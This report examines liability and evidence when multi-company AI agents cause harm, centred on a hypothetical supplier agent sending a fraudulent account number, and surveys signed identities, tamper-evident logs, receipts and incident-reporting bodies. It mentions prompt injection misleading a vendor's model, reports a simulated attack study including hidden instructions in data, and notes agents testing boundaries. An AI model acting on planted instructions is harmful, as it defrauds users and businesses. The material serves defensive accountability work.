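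The supplier is the most promising defendant because the firm has a direct relationship with it. The supplier might first demand the deposit again, since it never received the money, but the firm could answer that it followed the instructions of the supplier's own agent. That argument hardly depends on whether an intruder altered the supplier's database, a planted instruction misled vendor B's model, or the model made a mistake. In each case the supplier's agent sent the false number, and the firm has the message as evidence.

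The supplier could deny that its agent sent the number. The firm's copy comes from its own system, so a court would want the supplier's record of the same A2A task or, if the companies had one, a signed record. The supplier could also argue that the number was correct when it left the supplier's systems.

Even a firm that proves where the number came from may recover only part of its loss, because it had the supplier's correct account number on file and did not compare the two. An American case from before the spread of agents gives some idea of how a court might approach this. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker got into a car dealer's email and sent false bank details to the buyer, another dealer, who paid the hacker. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court to determine whether either dealer's carelessness had contributed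 to the fraud. In the purchasing example, a court would want to know how well the supplier protected its agent and why the firm let its own agent pay a new account without a check.

Negligence claims against the supplier or vendor B would need much more evidence. American courts can order people outside a lawsuit to produce documents, so the firm could try to obtain vendor B's log without suing it, but would first have to learn vendor B's name, which A2A does not reveal. If the supplier complains about the missing deposit after 45 days and vendor B deletes its logs after 30, the logs would be gone before the firm could seek an order. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to stop deleting relevant records, but vendor B would have no reason to expect one.

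### Joint liability and divided evidence

One view is that existing law can handle AI agents whose actions involve several companies. It already deals with cars and aircraft, whose parts come from many suppliers. A claimant who can sue the maker of the whole product does not have to identify the faulty part. The companies can divide the bill among themselves afterwards, which they are better placed to do because they have the technical records and contracts with one another. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* calls the right to disclosure the directive's most significant innovation, because manufacturers have long known far more about their products than the people those products injure. AB 316 also supports this view, since it stops a company from blaming its agent for acting on its own.

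The opposing view is that claims will fail because no claimant can assemble the evidence. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, argues that the law assigns duties to particular roles, such as provider and deployer, which do not match a whole agent workflow, and that another company may control the logs a supervisor needs. Traces and documents cannot support an assessment of liability if they do not show who controlled each part of the workflow and when somebody could have intervened. These conclusions come from a discussion rather than a study of court cases, but they fit the technical evidence on missing and unlinked records.

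Joint liability does not always help the firm, because it applies only to companies that a court has already found liable. Suppose the firm knows that one of three independent companies caused its loss, and its evidence makes each equally likely to be the one. A claimant in an American civil case normally has to show that a defendant's responsibility is more likely than not. The chance for each company is only one in three, so the firm would lose against all three.

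American courts sometimes relax this rule. In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters fired carelessly towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. The court made each hunter prove that he had not caused the injury, but the injured man had already shown that both were careless. The firm cannot show that the supplier, vendor B and whoever else handled the message were all careless, because it lacks the records that might prove it.

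Each view therefore seems right about different cases. If one company is liable to the claimant for the whole chain, divided records are mainly a problem for the companies when they split the cost. The maker of the home agent is in this position, and so, largely, is the supplier under its contract with the firm. If the claimant has no contract and faces several independent companies, the missing records can decide the case. This would often be true for someone who loses savings because a stranger's agent acted on false data, or for a company whose website an unidentified agent had overloaded.

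More disclosure would help these claimants, but it would reduce other people's privacy. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the logs used to hold an agent accountable can also become a form of surveillance, since they may contain medical details or private messages. They suggest keeping routine data and evidence of incidents for different periods, and giving investigators only the parts they need. The directive similarly limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, but a judge can apply that limit only to records that still exist.

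Courts have not yet decided enough cases to show which kind is more common. The Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. EU member states will have to publish final appeal judgments under the new directive, and the European Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on how the directive is working. The published judgments will not cover people who never sued because they could not find out whose agent had harmed them.

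## Designs for agent identity and records that cannot be quietly altered

If the supplier denied that its agent had sent the false account number, the firm would have only its own copy of the message, which it could have edited. Several designs from 2026 try to let companies that distrust each other rely on each other's records. They combine an agent identity that outsiders can check, a signed statement of who the agent is acting for, and a log that is hard to alter without leaving evidence.

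### An identity that another company can check

These designs depend on digital signatures. Each agent has a private key, which its software keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The software signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message.

Because a valid signature does not show which company the signing key belongs to, the company issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to one of its agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has several drafts on agent identity. An early one (IETF, 2026) would give the purchasing agent an address such as `spiffe://valve-buyer.example/purchasing`, where the first part names the organisation and the second names the agent.

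Companies also have to agree on whose certificates to accept. Under *InterSAGE* (2026), every agent's certificate leads back to one global authority. A company can then check an agent it has never dealt with, but everyone has to trust that authority. Other designs let each company certify its own agents and exchange public keys with its partners in advance. This suits a firm and its regular supplier but does not help a website identify an unknown agent.

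Many agents run on platforms that each serve thousands of customers. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes that the platform sign for each agent under an identifier that it never reassigns. A payment provider would set up trust once for each customer of the platform, and could then tell that customer's agents apart by their identifiers.

### Who the agent is acting for

An identity does not show whose instructions an agent is following. Many web services handle this with OAuth, a standard under which an authorisation server gives a program an access token, a pass that the program shows to the service it wants to use. In a procedure called token exchange, a program trades its token for a new one meant for another service. Suppose the purchasing agent handed the deposit to a separate payment agent. The token for the payment provider could contain these fields:

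```json
{
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "aud": "payment-provider",
  "scope": "pay",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first `sub` identifies the employee, the outer `act` identifies the agent now acting for the employee, and the inner `act` identifies the agent that passed on the task. The firm's authorisation server signs the token, so neither agent can change the names unnoticed. Under the token exchange standard, the inner names are for information only, and a service must not use them to decide whether to allow a request.

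The scope `pay` sets no limit on the amount or the recipient. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add such limits. If the employee had approved a payment only to the account on file, the payment provider could have refused to pay the fraudster's account.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz also propose putting a trace identifier and the chain of names in the token. An outsider could not forge the identifier there as easily as in an unsigned `traceparent` header. They also propose separate records for each change of authority, such as when a user lets an agent write to a calendar that it could previously only read. An auditor could replay these records to work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

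The chain can break at a service that does not use OAuth. Sweeney (2026), an engineer commenting on the proposal, asked how it would handle steps that rely on cookies or API keys, which work like passwords for programs. If the supplier's agent opens the stock database with an API key that other programs share, the database has no signed record of who the agent was acting for. The chain can also reveal who a company's staff and partners are. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest that a company replace the names with a meaningless identifier before a request leaves its network, and keep the means of linking that identifier back to the names.

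### A log with three entries

A hash is a short value that software computes from a piece of data. Changing even one character produces a different hash. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The table shows a chain that the supplier's agent might keep, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. The supplier signs every entry.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
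|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm's agent orders forty valves | None | `7c1e` |
| 2 | The stock database shows 112 valves | `7c1e` | `b940` |
| 3 | The agent replies, giving an account number ending in 8842 | `b940` | `2fd3` |

The next table shows what someone who has only this log and the supplier's public key could detect.

| What happened | Detectable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder edited entry 2 | Yes | Its hash no longer matches the `b940` in entry 3 |
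| An intruder deleted entry 2 | Yes | Entry 3 refers to an entry that is missing |
| An intruder without the private key edited entry 3 | Yes | The signature no longer matches |
| Somebody deleted entry 3 | No | Entries 1 and 2 form a valid shorter log |
| The supplier rewrote entry 3 and signed it again | No | The new entry is valid |
| The agent looked up the bank details without logging it | No | The chain has no gap |
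| The agent logged a false stock figure | No | The hash protects the entry, whether or not it is true |

In a dispute, the supplier is the party with a reason to change the log, and it holds the private key. It could replace 8842 with the correct number, compute a new hash and sign the entry again. But anyone outside the company who already had a copy of the original hash, `2fd3`, could detect the change, because it is practically impossible to write a different entry with the same hash.

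An outside copy would not reveal the unlogged lookup. Some designs try to prevent such gaps by saving the record before the action. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, blocks an action if the software cannot save its record, and a draft IETF audit-trail format also includes recording before execution. These rules help only when the action passes through the software that enforces them. To find an action that bypassed that software, an investigator needs a record from elsewhere, such as the database's own log.

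### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, combine certificates, checks on requests and a chained log. In one of their cases, an agent at one university asks an agent at another to mark a student as having graduated. The two organisations have exchanged only the public keys with which they sign certificates. Under the design, the second organisation's software makes four checks:

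1. The signature matches the agent that sent the request.
2. The first organisation issued the agent's certificate, which is still valid, and the second organisation has not cut off the first.
3. The second organisation's own agent is running the approved model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions).
4. Each time that agent tries to read or write data, the rules allow it. An outside request may lead to a read but never to a write.

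In a trial run without these checks, the second agent saved the change. With them, the software blocked the write.

Nguyen and Husain simulated 14 kinds of attack on two organisations. They tried each attack in five wordings on five models, three times each, and a panel of models judged whether the attack had failed. The table gives the overall result and the results for seven of the attacks.

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
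|---|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials asks for data | 20% | 100% |
| Somebody secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| An agent uses an expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Somebody submits the same transaction twice | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Data contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
| An agent combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
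| All 14 | 43% | 84% |

Nguyen and Husain filled in some of the figures for three of the 14 attacks by reasoning. For the other 11, the share of attacks stopped rose from 40% to 80%. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible next to a model call that lasts seconds, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before (92% against 91%).

ATI was most reliable on questions that fixed code could decide, such as whether a certificate had expired. It would probably have let the false account number through, because the supplier's agent had a valid identity and none of the checks looks for planted instructions or altered data.

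The simulation is also weak evidence about companies that distrust each other, because all the organisations ran inside one program. When one organisation sent a request to another, the only check on entry was whether the receiver had cut off the sender. Nguyen and Husain have released software that lets a company demand a signed report of the model, tools and prompt that a caller's agent is using, but they did not use that software for the figures above. The caller's own computer produces the report, so a dishonest caller could fake it.

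For each permitted read or write, ATI's log records the agent that asked, the model that acted, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments. An auditor can use the hash to confirm a payment order that somebody produces, but cannot read the order from the log. The log does not yet cover prompts, reasoning, outputs or who delegated the task. The supplier's log would therefore show the stock query but not the reply with the false account number. In a short test, the log exposed edited entries but not the deletion of entries from the end, which is also the weakness in the three-entry example.

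The log can also flag a request that reads private data from two offices for a person to review. That worked because one program recorded both reads. If the offices belonged to different companies with separate logs, each company would see a single ordinary read.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, make it harder for a company to rewrite its own log by publishing a hash of the log outside the company. They also record more about each action. An entry has eight parts:

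- the action the model proposed
- the rules that the software checked
- any human approval
- what the software ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents and data the agent had used
- the software versions
- who delegated the task

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because vendors may forbid customers to keep it.

The delegation part includes the hash of the log entry in which the other agent handed over the task. In the purchasing example, the supplier's log would contain the hash of the firm's entry for the order. If the firm later changed that entry, it would no longer match the hash in the supplier's log.

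In the main tests, the recorder grouped entries into batches of 100. It hashed the entries in pairs, then hashed the results in pairs, and continued until one hash remained, called the Merkle root. It then linked each batch to the one before with this formula:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, R_{t−1} is the linked value for the previous batch, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the hash function. The recorder posts R_t on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. To prove that an entry was in a batch of 100, the supplier would disclose that entry and about seven hashes, and could keep the other 99 entries private.

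Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with ten positions in a log of 10,000 events and measured how often each version revealed it.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Published batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two different histories | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

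The hash chain scored 90% because it missed changes to the last entry. Only publication revealed when there were two versions of the history, because each was consistent on its own. Without publication, a company could show one version to its customer and another to a court.

Another test involved a dispute between two organisations. One organisation's agent had given a task to the other's, the resulting action had caused harm, and the organisations disagreed about whether anyone had authorised it. Every version of the log, even the plain one, contained enough information to settle the question, but only the published version let an outsider check the evidence without trusting either side's keys or servers. The researchers wrote both the scenario and the questions, so the test does not show how often real logs would contain the answer.

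Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Publishing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to alter an entry before publication. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. Most of the events tested were synthetic, but 38 came from a real coding agent.

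They did not test the recorder against simpler alternatives, such as a timestamping service, and they accept that a simpler alternative may work better for companies that can agree on it in advance. The firm and the supplier could name a timestamping service in their contract. A public blockchain is more useful to companies that have made no such agreement.

The supplier could still delay publication, or lose the entries and leave the firm with proof that a log existed but no record of what it contained. The recorder also misses any action that bypasses it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which software it is running, but they have not built this.

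### A common trace between agents

Even an unaltered log may not explain why an agent took an action. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes that every agent in a chain record the task it received, the rules and limits it checked, why it chose a tool or another agent, the tasks it passed on, and its output. Identifiers would link each record to the record of the agent that assigned the task, much as a span in a trace links to its parent.

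In the purchasing example, the supplier's record could show whether its agent compared the bank details with an approved list before sending them. If the record listed no such check, the firm would have some evidence of carelessness, which it would need for a negligence claim.

Solozobov has not built or tested the protocol, so there are no figures for its speed or accuracy. Solozobov instead rates, by personal judgement, how well different kinds of decision system can supply six kinds of evidence. Software that follows fixed rules supplies five of the six by design, while multi-agent systems fully supply none and partly supply two. With the protocol and two related proposals for combining evidence and assigning responsibility, multi-agent systems would partly supply four. They still could not supply the other two, which are the logic of a decision and the point at which it would have gone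 the other way.

Agents would also report their own reasons, and a model can give a plausible reason that played no part in its choice. Solozobov accepts this and wants mechanical evidence for each stated reason, such as proof that the software ran the check.

Responsibility can sometimes be assigned among several agents without such a protocol, although the paper argues that this is structurally impossible. OpenAI and Hugging Face used leftover files to find out whose agents were responsible, and the firm may be able to hold the supplier to its contract with little more than the supplier's message.

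### Companies that will not cooperate

The main objection to the protocol, which Solozobov states, is that an operator cannot make a commercial vendor's agent produce internal records, so the protocol works fully only where every company cooperates. The other designs have the same weakness, because the vendor would have to issue certificates for Agent Trust Infrastructure or install the Flight Recorder. A2A lets agents keep their internal work private, and companies with more to hide have less reason to give up that privacy.

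How much this matters depends on what the vendor does. If the supplier uses vendor B only for a model, the supplier's own software handles the text of every request and answer. The supplier could tell from that text whether the model had changed the account number, even if B kept the model's reasoning secret. Solozobov suggests putting software around a vendor's service to collect this kind of evidence. But if the supplier gives the task to another company's agent, which uses its own tools, the supplier might see only the final answer.

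In another approach, companies sign only what crosses their boundary. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt containing the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the answer. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log.

A Sello receipt could settle whether the supplier's agent sent the false account number. The receipt would contain a hash of the agent's reply, so the firm could produce the message and show that it matched the hash. The supplier would not have to reveal its database, its prompts or the name of vendor B. The receipt would not show how the number came to be wrong.

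Receipts require little computing time and storage. On a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time needed to send it to a public log. Each receipt took up 467 bytes.

Figuera also describes several gaps. A log operator could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and each of the ten would pass every check. An agent that works without calling a participating service leaves no receipts. A service could also sign a false receipt to help the agent's operator, or decline to issue receipts at all. Figuera puts current adoption at zero. Receipts require less from a vendor than a full internal trace does, but the vendor must still consent.

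Figuera suggests that the law could require receipts, payment systems could pay only services that issue them, or customers could pay more for them. The payment route looks most practical for purchases, because a payment provider can withhold the money until it has the receipt. The legal route would need new rules or standards, since the AI Act's logging articles do not mention receipts.

The firm could also require receipts in its contract with the supplier. The contract could specify the supplier's public key and state that if a receipt is missing, the firm's copy of the message counts as accurate. That would give the supplier a reason to issue receipts even for orders that go wrong. After building the system for a customer large enough to insist on it, the supplier could offer receipts to smaller customers at little extra cost.

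Contracts and purchasing power would not stop an unknown agent from overloading a website. The site could block agents without signatures, but if Arkose's traffic figures are right, that would also block nearly all of its legitimate agent visitors.

### Standards work at the IETF and NIST

Signatures and receipts are more useful if companies use the same formats. The IETF has made more progress on identity than on audit records. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply OAuth and existing methods of identifying programs to agents. Kasselman and colleagues work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. By September, the IETF's working group on identity for programs, WIMSE, had adopted their draft. WIMSE is also developing a credential format that the released Agent Trust Infrastructure software uses. According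 to notes from an IETF meeting in July, the people writing the format hoped to finish it before the next meeting, in San Francisco.

Audit records have no such group. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to form one. It proposed common record formats and a way to pass audit information between companies, and had backers from Ericsson, Fraunhofer and Microsoft. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) set out a revised design in September, but it was still an individual draft that no working group had adopted.

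The US standards agency NIST opened a consultation in February with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST asked about identity and permissions, auditing agents, and preventing anyone from later denying their actions. Galluzzo (2026) said the paper drew more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November conference session about a planned demonstration project. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of the comments. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the February paper used "AI". The centre is still asking for advice on the project's scope and on whether a demonstration is the best way to help.

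## Proposals for who should hold the joined record

A joined record links several parties' records of a trajectory. For the valve purchase, it would combine the records of the firm, the email tool, the supplier and the payment provider. Common formats would make these records easier to combine, but somebody would still have to collect them. The joined record could be held by the operator, a cloud or monitoring company, the model vendors acting together, or an independent body.

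### Where the ideas come from

Two papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI set out most of these ideas. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed three measures. Agent identifiers would tell others that an agent is involved and perhaps which one. With real-time monitoring, software would check an agent's actions as they happen. Activity logs would record inputs and outputs for later investigation.

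Monitoring does not require logging. A messaging app can delete a harmful message that trips a filter without keeping a copy of the conversation, and a model vendor can block a request the same way. This protects customers' privacy but leaves investigators no record to examine.

Chan and colleagues describe a regulator who receives reports of an agent running financial scams. If the agent's payments carried an identifier, the regulator could use it to look up a file about the agent, find the company that deploys it, and ask that company to investigate the agent or shut it down. They call this file an agent card. A2A uses the same name, but their card could also name the user, the developers and the cloud provider, and list earlier incidents.

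In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) focused on the systems around agents. They compared these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, and making an agent behave better to training a driver. The table shows how far six of the ideas in the two papers have progressed.

| Idea | Paper | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | 2024 | A2A agent cards; signed web requests from a few agents |
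| Real-time monitoring | 2024 | Operators' gateways; vendors' monitoring of their own services |
| Activity logs | 2024 | Traces and session logs, which each company keeps separately |
| Identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company | 2025 | Sign-in at individual services; draft standards for use between companies |
| Incident reporting | 2025 | Companies' own disclosures; a draft industry scheme |
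| Rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions | 2025 | Reversals in some fields, such as banks' handling of fraud |

Companies have made the most progress on measures they can take alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature.

### Four candidates and the twelve steps

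The table compares the four candidates on the valve purchase, assuming that every company keeps perfect logs.

| Candidate | Steps in its records | Why it might do the job | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, through a gateway | 7 of 12 | It bears most of the losses | In use |
| A monitoring company that serves the firm and the supplier | 10 of 12 | Its customers pay for it | In use for single customers |
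| Model vendors A and B together | 4 of 12 | They want to keep criminals off their services | An agreement to share warnings; log searches only in experiments |
| An independent body | None until companies send theirs | Members or a government give it the task | Proposals and drafts |

### The operator's gateway

A gateway in front of the purchasing agent would handle the agent's model calls, tool calls and messages to and from the supplier. The gateway would receive the employee's request only as part of the first model call, so it would directly record one fewer step than the firm would.

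The gateway is also a good place for a rule that compares account numbers with those on file before a payment order leaves the company.

The firm also doesn't have to wait for others to act. Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that tools for stepping in when an agent malfunctions are useful even if few others adopt them, whereas an agent's identifier works only if other companies recognise it.

But a gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. If the firm buys its agent as a hosted service, the agent may call models and tools from its maker's servers. The firm would then need the maker to route those calls through the gateway or send the firm copies of them.

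Alerts also take up people's time. If the firm's agents carry out 2,000 tasks a day and the gateway wrongly flags 2% of them, somebody has to check 40 false alarms a day, which takes nearly seven hours at ten minutes each. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore alerts that come too often. The firm could have another model check the alerts first, but that costs money, and a cheaper model may miss more problems.

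In a dispute, the firm would rely on a record it kept itself. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends controls outside the model that limit what an agent may do and keep records that others can verify independently. Signed logs could provide such records, but they would cover only the firm's side.

### Cloud and monitoring companies

A monitoring company that served both the firm and the supplier could hold records of every step except the mailbox query and the instruction to the bank. If the email tool and the payment provider were also customers, it could hold records of all twelve steps. This arrangement would need little new technology, since companies already send telemetry to such services.

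The main obstacle is consent. Each customer pays to store its own records and expects the monitoring company to keep them from other customers. After a fraud, the supplier would have little reason to let its records be joined. The two companies could agree in advance in their supply contract that the monitoring company would join their records for any disputed order.

A cloud provider normally knows less about a customer's agents. It can measure how much computing power the customer uses, but encryption and contracts may keep it from reading the agents' messages. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest that cloud providers look for very large deployments of agents and ask those customers to prove that they use measures such as identifiers. This could reveal an operator running thousands of copies of an open-weight model, which no model vendor would see, but it would not help with a single order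 for valves.

Wider monitoring would also give cloud providers a great deal of power. A few companies dominate the market, and Chan and colleagues argue that monitoring all their users would amount to monitoring much of society. Some of these companies also sell models and agents, so monitoring might let them learn about their rivals' customers.

### Model vendors sharing signals

Vendors A and B would have direct records of only four steps, but comparing the text in those records could show whether somebody changed the account number between B's model and the purchasing agent.

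Neither vendor would have a reason to make this comparison, because the payment looks ordinary to A and the order looks ordinary to B. Vendors have more reason to cooperate against criminals. In the Mexican intrusion, one intruder used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If either company had noticed the attack and sent the other a server address or a distinctive filename, the other could have searched its own logs for it.

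The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, offers one channel for such warnings. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced models. The forum is for companies that develop such models, so most tool companies, payment providers and affected parties are outside it. A warning about a threat also contains much less information than the record of a whole task.

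The signers of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 promise to share alerts about serious incidents. They include six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign, and the text sets no deadlines. Even a working alert system would probably not cover an error as small as one misdirected deposit.

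Vendors can also publish what they find. Wheatley (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, that OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents along with its own reporting framework. Such disclosures help other companies learn from mistakes, but outsiders cannot tell from them what the company missed or chose to omit.

Chocron and colleagues designed and tested a vendor log-search protocol that starts with an investigator's request, so that operators would not have to register every agent in advance or reveal their identities all the time. No vendor is known to offer the protocol as a service.

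Vendors' records also leave out the effects of an agent's actions on others. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes harmful code or instructions to another agent. The company that deploys the first agent would not see what the second agent did with them.

### An independent body

An independent body would have no records of its own, but it could receive reports from people who have no contract with any of the companies. Reports from affected parties may be the only outside source of information on agents that run locally. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads.

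The body could also answer lookup requests. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the link between an agent and its owner, and reveal it only to authorised parties. A licence plate works in roughly the same way, identifying a car without showing everyone on the road who owns it.

In the purchasing example, suppose the supplier had registered vendor B's name with the intermediary. After the fraud, the firm could ask the intermediary to find every company that handled the order and request that they keep their logs. B could receive that request before deleting its logs, without the firm having to learn B's name. This would work only if the supplier registered B truthfully, which an impostor would have good reason not to do.

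The most detailed industry plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), from the Open Secure AI Alliance. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Participants would have to disclose certain mishaps with agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. Cybersecurity Dive adds that they would face deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers.

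*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes reviews that would cover models, safeguards, tools, monitoring, human work and suppliers, with findings that no single vendor could control. Such a review would come close to a joined record. SAFE would also collect reports of near misses, which companies rarely publish, such as an agent testing a boundary and failing to cross it.

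SAFE is still a plan, however. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the draft as a request for comments. The draft emphasises shared learning over blame or enforcement, which may encourage companies to report their mistakes. But a person who has lost money needs to know who was at fault, and a confidential report may not help with that.

Microsoft suggests that governments treat these needs separately. Companies would have to report defined critical incidents and work together to contain them, and they would have a protected way to share near misses and warning signs. This seems sensible, because few companies would voluntarily report a near miss if doing so could lead to a fine. The proposal does not help with harm that is serious for the victim but falls below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

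Governments could also run part of the system themselves. Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. Because such a center would combine intelligence about threats, it would be better suited to handling intrusions than payment disputes. NIST's more basic work, a consultation on identifying and auditing agents, could produce common methods but would not decide who holds the records.

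A reporting body would also need enough staff to assess what it receives. Chan and colleagues want agents to be able to file reports too, since they may detect other agents' misbehavior. But AI could produce thousands of convincing false reports, and an attacker might send them to distract investigators from a real incident. Requiring proof of identity would reduce false reports but might deter people with good reason to stay anonymous.

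### Deeper access to one company

Outside evaluators have made more progress in getting access to a single company. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from the evaluator METR "employee-like access". It said it could not publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators would see more than the public and publish their conclusions.

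METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value and limits of this approach. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on that material, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check it.

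OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. The company signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. One of the agreements is a six-week pilot with Transluce, which says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's tests for behaviour such as deception.

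The White House accord extends outside scrutiny to more companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

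These arrangements allow a much closer look at a company than an incident report would. They also show that a company will sometimes let outsiders read sensitive material. But an evaluator inside vendor A could at best find the three model calls for the valve purchase among everything else the vendor handles, and would still have no access to the supplier's database or the payment provider's log. An investigator who wanted similar access to all the companies would have to negotiate with each one, and each might insist on its own redactions.

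### Surveillance and personal data

If agents do more of people's work, records of the agents' activity will also show more of what those people do. Chan and colleagues note that agents may be easier to monitor than humans, because their activity passes through a few central companies. A government or a vendor could use a system built for fraud investigations to monitor lawful behaviour.

One reply is to limit access by purpose. Chan and colleagues distinguish between totals, records without identities, and records that identify people. They also suggest limiting how many records someone can see, for instance by approving each search or requiring a reason for each record. Shi and DiFranzo propose different views for different audiences, all linked to the same action and source record. The table applies these ideas to the purchase.

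| Who asks | What they want to know | What the holder could provide |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Where the account number changed | The relevant messages, with other customers' data removed |
| The supplier | Whether the firm ordered the payment | The time, amount and account number |
| A regulator studying fraud | How often agents pay altered accounts | Monthly totals |
| A researcher | Which warning signs come before such payments | Records without names or account numbers |

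Removing names does not always prevent identification. If only one factory ordered forty valves from a particular supplier that week, its competitors might recognise it. Jenkins and colleagues suggest checking whether each party can answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

Researchers can avoid real people's data altogether by giving agents test tasks, as *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes. These tests are a good way to find out which companies pass on trace context or keep useful logs, but they can't show what happened to a particular customer's money.

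Short retention limits how much anyone can misuse or steal. Chan and colleagues cite a Google service that promised business customers no logging but kept records for 72 hours to make it workable. That would be long enough to investigate an attack that somebody notices at once, but far too short if the supplier complained about the missing deposit 45 days later.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping evidence of incidents for longer than routine records. This would work only if the first company to notice an incident warned the others before they were due to delete their records. SAFE's proposed duties to notify others and preserve records could help, but only with incidents that somebody has noticed.

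### Trade secrets and competition law

A joined record could reveal a vendor's prompts, prices and subcontractors. A vendor can reasonably object to giving these to a customer, especially one that also buys from its rivals. Having each vendor search its own records avoids much of this problem, but investigators then have to trust that the vendor searched properly.

An independent investigator could instead read the confidential material and publish only the conclusions, as METR does. This works better for a dispute between two companies than for public oversight, because the firm mainly needs to know where the false account number came from, while the public may want to judge the investigator's reasoning.

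Cooperation between competitors can also raise problems under competition law. If rival suppliers could read one another's order records, they could learn each other's prices and coordinate future ones. Model vendors that agreed to ban the same customers might shut a business out of much of the market, perhaps because of one vendor's mistake.

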